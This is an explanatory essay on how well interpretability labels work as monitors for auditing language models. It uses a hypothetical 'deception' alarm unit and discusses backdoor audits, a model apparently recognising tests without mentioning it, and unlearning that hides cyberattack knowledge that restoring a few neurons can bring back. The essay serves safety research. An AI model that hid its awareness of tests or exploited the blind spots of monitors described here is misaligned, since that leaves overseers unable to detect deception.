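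## 2021 to 2026: what ill-fitting labels mean for checking AI systems

A wrong label for a curve detector does little harm, but researchers also want labels that people can act on. An auditor checking a language model before release might use a unit labelled "deception" to tell when the model is lying. A conservation group might trust a bird classifier because it has a unit labelled "wing".

Anthropic already uses readings of a model's internals in audits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding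 rather than true descriptions, so these descriptions needed checking, which the team did with independent methods.

According to a 2026 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers typically find features such as those for distress or evaluation awareness in worrying conversations, and can then use them to monitor other conversations.

### Using a labelled unit as an alarm

Suppose an auditor collects 100,000 responses from a language model, of which 2,600 are deceptive. One unit activates on 10,000 of the responses. The auditor reads the 100 that activate it most, finds that all of them are deceptive, and labels the unit "deception". But of the other 9,900 responses that activate the unit, only 1,980 (a fifth) are deceptive. The remaining 520 deceptive responses don't activate it.

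If the auditor uses the unit as an alarm, the results depend on the activation threshold that sets it off. The middle row assumes that the one-fifth share holds at every level below the top 100.

| Responses that set off the alarm | Deceptive | False alarms | Deceptive responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 that activate the unit | 2,080 | 7,920 | 520 (20%) |
| The strongest 3,000 | 680 | 2,320 | 1,920 (74%) |
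| The strongest 100 | 100 | 0 | 2,500 (96%) |

The label fits everything the auditor read, but the alarm doesn't work well at any setting. About four in five alarms are false at the most sensitive setting, and the strictest setting misses nearly all the deception.

A test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses could hide the problem. The unit fires for 80% of deceptive responses and about 8% of honest ones, so with 1,000 of each it would give 800 correct alarms and 81 false ones. The auditor would find that 91% of alarms were correct, but only 21% are correct among the original 100,000 responses, where honest ones outnumber deceptive ones by about 37 to 1.

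For comparison, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude judge after each response whether the conversation involved misuse. Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. An alarm with the same rates on the 100,000 responses would catch 2,028 of the deceptive ones and raise 974 false alarms. The comparison is rough because the task is different and the stronger classifier makes mistakes too.

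Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations. That is a good reason to focus on strong activations when explaining what a neuron does for the model, but the alarm also has to catch deception when activations are weaker. In the example, limiting the alarm to the strongest 3,000 responses, those above the 97th percentile, would still miss 74% of the deception.

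### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Reading more examples doesn't help much if they all come from the same kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, using four collections of text. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most. These are examples for neuron 221:

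| Collection | What the strongest example sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They describe historical events, or begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Someone who had seen only the Quora questions might have confidently labelled neuron 221 "song meanings". The neuron was not unusual, since those the team examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

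To check that the patterns were not imagined, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the strongest activations or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found in image networks.

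Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so a different group of sentences ranks highest in each one. A trait shared by the top sentences in one collection therefore doesn't necessarily show what the direction represents.

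The result may overstate the problem for other neurons. Bolukbasi's neurons are entries in the output of BERT's last layer, which is closer to the running total that neurons add to than to the neurons in the 2026 studies. There is less reason to expect single entries in that output to be meaningful, so it is not very surprising that random directions did just as well.

But the advice to test a label on several collections applies to any unit. testingthewaters points out that one of the original reasons for studying models' internals was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A label tested only on familiar text is least reliable in those situations.

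### Scoring automatic descriptions

Large models have too many neurons for people to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the labeling of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation for each token and asked it for a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then guessed the activations using only the description. The description's score is the correlation between the guessed and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated numbers.

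Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI, over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

A low score can mean that the neuron does several jobs or that GPT-4 missed something a person would have noticed. OpenAI also mentions that a neuron could represent a single concept people have no word for, like unit E, the streak detector. The score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

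A high score can be misleading as well. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for one token in a passage, 2 for two others and 0 for the remaining seven. If the guess is 10 for the first token and 0 for the rest, the correlation is

$$\frac{86}{\sqrt{88.4 \times 90}} \approx 0.96$$

The description misses two of the three tokens that activate the neuron but scores almost perfectly because correlation gives so much weight to the strongest activation. The same effect would raise the score of the auditor's "deception" label.

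*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions that GPT-4 had rated best, those for the top 0.6% of neurons. The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fit their descriptions, and only half of their firings were on such texts. If someone used such a neuron as an alarm on texts similar to those in the test, it would miss 36% of the texts that fit the label, and half of its alarms would be for something else.

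Descriptions have improved since. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. But the descriptions still mostly cover when a neuron fires, and one of them did not mention the name that Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron adds.

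#### Several descriptions for one neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) drops the assumption that one description per neuron is enough. Its method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups of similar texts, and has a language model describe each group. OpenAI had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and the indefinite article.

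The team tested each description by comparing texts written to match it with unrelated texts. The score is the chance that a matching text activates the neuron more strongly than an unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for groups of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

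The 0.85 is less impressive than it looks because borrowed descriptions reach 0.65 when only the best of five counts. The real descriptions are better than the borrowed ones by either measure, but on average they are not very accurate.

For the "deception" unit, PRISM would use the 1,000 responses, out of 100,000, that activate the unit most strongly. Because 720 of those 1,000 are honest, PRISM might reveal other things the unit responds to, which the auditor missed by reading only the top 100. It would still miss anything that appears only among the weaker activations. Since PRISM always makes five groups, five different descriptions don't prove that a neuron responds to five different things.

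### Plausible explanations from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched the emotions by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights. This network had learned nothing, but some directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some accuracy.

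The correlations were mostly luck, and the paper expects them to disappear after a standard correction for the number of tests. An auditor searching for a deception neuron could be fooled in the same way. Suppose the auditor has ten deceptive responses and ten honest ones, and looks for a neuron that responds more strongly to every deceptive response than to any honest one. For a neuron that has nothing to do with deception, the chance of this is

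$$\frac{1}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1}{184{,}756}$$

A model with 460,000 such neurons should contain two or three that pass this test perfectly by chance. A somewhat larger test, with 20 responses of each kind, solves this problem because each neuron's probability of passing perfectly by chance drops to about one in 138 billion.

The probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, because such a network still turns different words into different activations. The probe can learn from these that "awful" and "wonderful" go with different labels, but that information was already in the reviews. A probe for deception could likewise detect words that are common in the deceptive examples, whether or not the model uses them to decide anything.

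The paper cites many other cases, including sparse autoencoders that found apparently meaningful features in random language models. According to the paper, a more fundamental problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well. Large networks often have more than one pathway that could produce a behaviour, so an experiment can confirm one explanation without ruling out the others. Comparing the network with a random one would not help with this, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

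### Could auditors label everything?

In their paper on toy models, Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility of labelling every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous, which could spare an auditor from relying on one doubtful alarm. This works only if something like the *strong feature hypothesis* is true, which holds that a model's whole computation consists of directions that each stand for one thing people can understand. There is good evidence that many features are directions, but it doesn't show that the whole computation consists of them.

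It is hard to decide which features belong on the list. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with room for nine directions might learn one for each combination, such as "red circle". This list is longer and more specific, but it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with enough directions could even learn one for each training example, and the resulting list would explain nothing about how the network works.

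Some directions may also play a role in the computation that corresponds to nothing in the input or output. For example, programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network has something similar, an auditor looking at the texts that activate it might find no pattern, because its meaning depends on the rest of the computation. Inventing a name for the direction would not help the auditor until someone understood that computation.

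A network may also contain knowledge that no direction represents. A chess program must move knights legally, but it need not store the rule for knight moves and look it up. Many small calculations may together produce legal moves. Some knowledge has to work like this, because a stored rule is useless without a process for applying it, and that process can't always depend on another stored rule. A tendency to deceive might be spread across a network in the same way, in which case a complete list of the network's directions could contain no entry for deception.

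Even a correct label may leave out what an auditor needs to know. A unit labeled as an Arabic detector might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar. If it responds to the alphabet, it will probably fire for Persian too and miss Arabic written in Latin letters.

Supporters of the feature-based approach can reasonably reply that sparse autoencoders have found many directions that reliably influence behaviour, and can be useful for exploring a model even if their lists of features are incomplete. It is also hard to test whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves many directions that people can't interpret. A clear counterexample would be a structure that has an identifiable function but can't be broken down into directions. Defenders could then widen the definition of "feature" to include it, but that would make the hypothesis a weaker claim.

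For an auditor, it makes little difference whether the entries missing from a feature list are unreadable directions or not directions at all. The lists have been far from complete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's rebuilt ones usually makes the model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this conversion to computing power is hard to get right, and that the autoencoders can still be useful. But an auditor who found no dangerous entry on such a list would have checked only part of the model.

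### Where imperfect labels still help

Labels can be useful even when they are incomplete or imprecise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on several safety tasks. They chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and what they added to the output. The neurons needed no extra training or labelled examples.

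These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a classifier is usually the better choice for an auditor who has many examples of a known danger. Neurons are more useful for a new danger that nobody has collected examples of yet.

Classifiers can also use features as their input. A 2024 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that classifiers for text about biological weapons could do about as well with a sparse autoencoder's features as with the raw activations. It still described raw activations as a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most. The researchers hoped that feature-based classifiers would fail in different cases from existing safeguards, so that the two could work together.

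Neurons worked better for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. Shone and Dunlap added the fixed list of numbers that a chosen neuron normally contributes, and this steered models about as well as trained methods did. Successful steering is easier to verify than a successful alarm, because one can see whether the behaviour changes.

The neurons also helped with audits of models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden flaws, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original to find those behind the new behaviour. Even a roughly correct label is useful here, because the auditor can test it by trying to provoke the behaviour. A wrong label wastes some of the auditor's time, which is less serious than an alarm failing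 to go off and possibly letting a dangerous model through.

#### Finding knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten

The same study examined *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. The usual check is a multiple-choice test with four options, where a score near 25% suggests the model is guessing. Some of the models scored about that low, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

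Shone and Dunlap then removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In some of them, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put suppressed answers back in first place.

With two of the unlearning methods, text about cybersecurity shifted the model's activations in a particular direction. When the researchers removed this shift, the model ranked the right answer first 72% to 84% of the time, up from 32% to 47%. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide knowledge rather than delete it.

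This is the study's most striking result, but it provides little evidence about whether labels are accurate. Comparing the probabilities of the answers doesn't involve neurons, and returning a neuron to its earlier state doesn't require knowing what it represents. The result shows that auditors can learn something important from a model's internals without relying on neuron labels.

### Checks before relying on a label

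Barez and colleagues say that one risk of using interpretability for safety is false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding. Four checks would reduce that risk for the "deception" unit.

The auditor should sample the unit's full range of activations. An afternoon is enough to read 100 random responses from the weaker 9,900. About 20 would be deceptive and the other 80 would be false alarms, so the auditor could estimate that roughly 12% to 28% of the weaker responses are deceptive. Misses are much harder to find this way, because only 520 of the 90,000 responses that don't activate the unit are deceptive. A random sample of 100 would more likely than not contain none. Starting with 100 responses already known to be deceptive works better, since about 20 of them would fail to activate the unit.

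The next check is to test on new data that separates deception from things that tend to accompany it. A unit that responds to the topic of lying would activate on an honest summary of a fraud trial but not on a calm lie about the weather. The test should include both, along with other languages and writing styles. High accuracy on familiar data can come from the wrong cue, as when bird-recognition networks predicted the colour of a wing from the head.

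Ablation shows whether the model uses the unit. A 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows three features that all look related to "blue" for the question of what colour a sapphire is. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, and in each group only one feature changed the model's answer when they reversed its effect. An auditor who picked a feature by its description could easily choose one that has no effect in that context.

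A unit can work as an alarm without passing this check, just as a barometer can warn of a storm without causing it. But if the unit is only correlated with deception, further training could break the correlation without making the model more honest. An auditor who wants to make the model honest by switching the unit off needs it to pass. Failing the check is less conclusive than passing it, because other units may compensate.

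Finally, the auditor should repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same texts and rule for choosing a unit. If the best unit in the random copy is almost as good at picking out deceptive responses, then most of the alarm's apparent success comes from the texts and the search rather than from anything the model learned about deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that comparing probes with a random-weights baseline removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. A partly trained copy is a stricter comparison because it can show whether the unit reflects something the model learned late in training or was already there early on.
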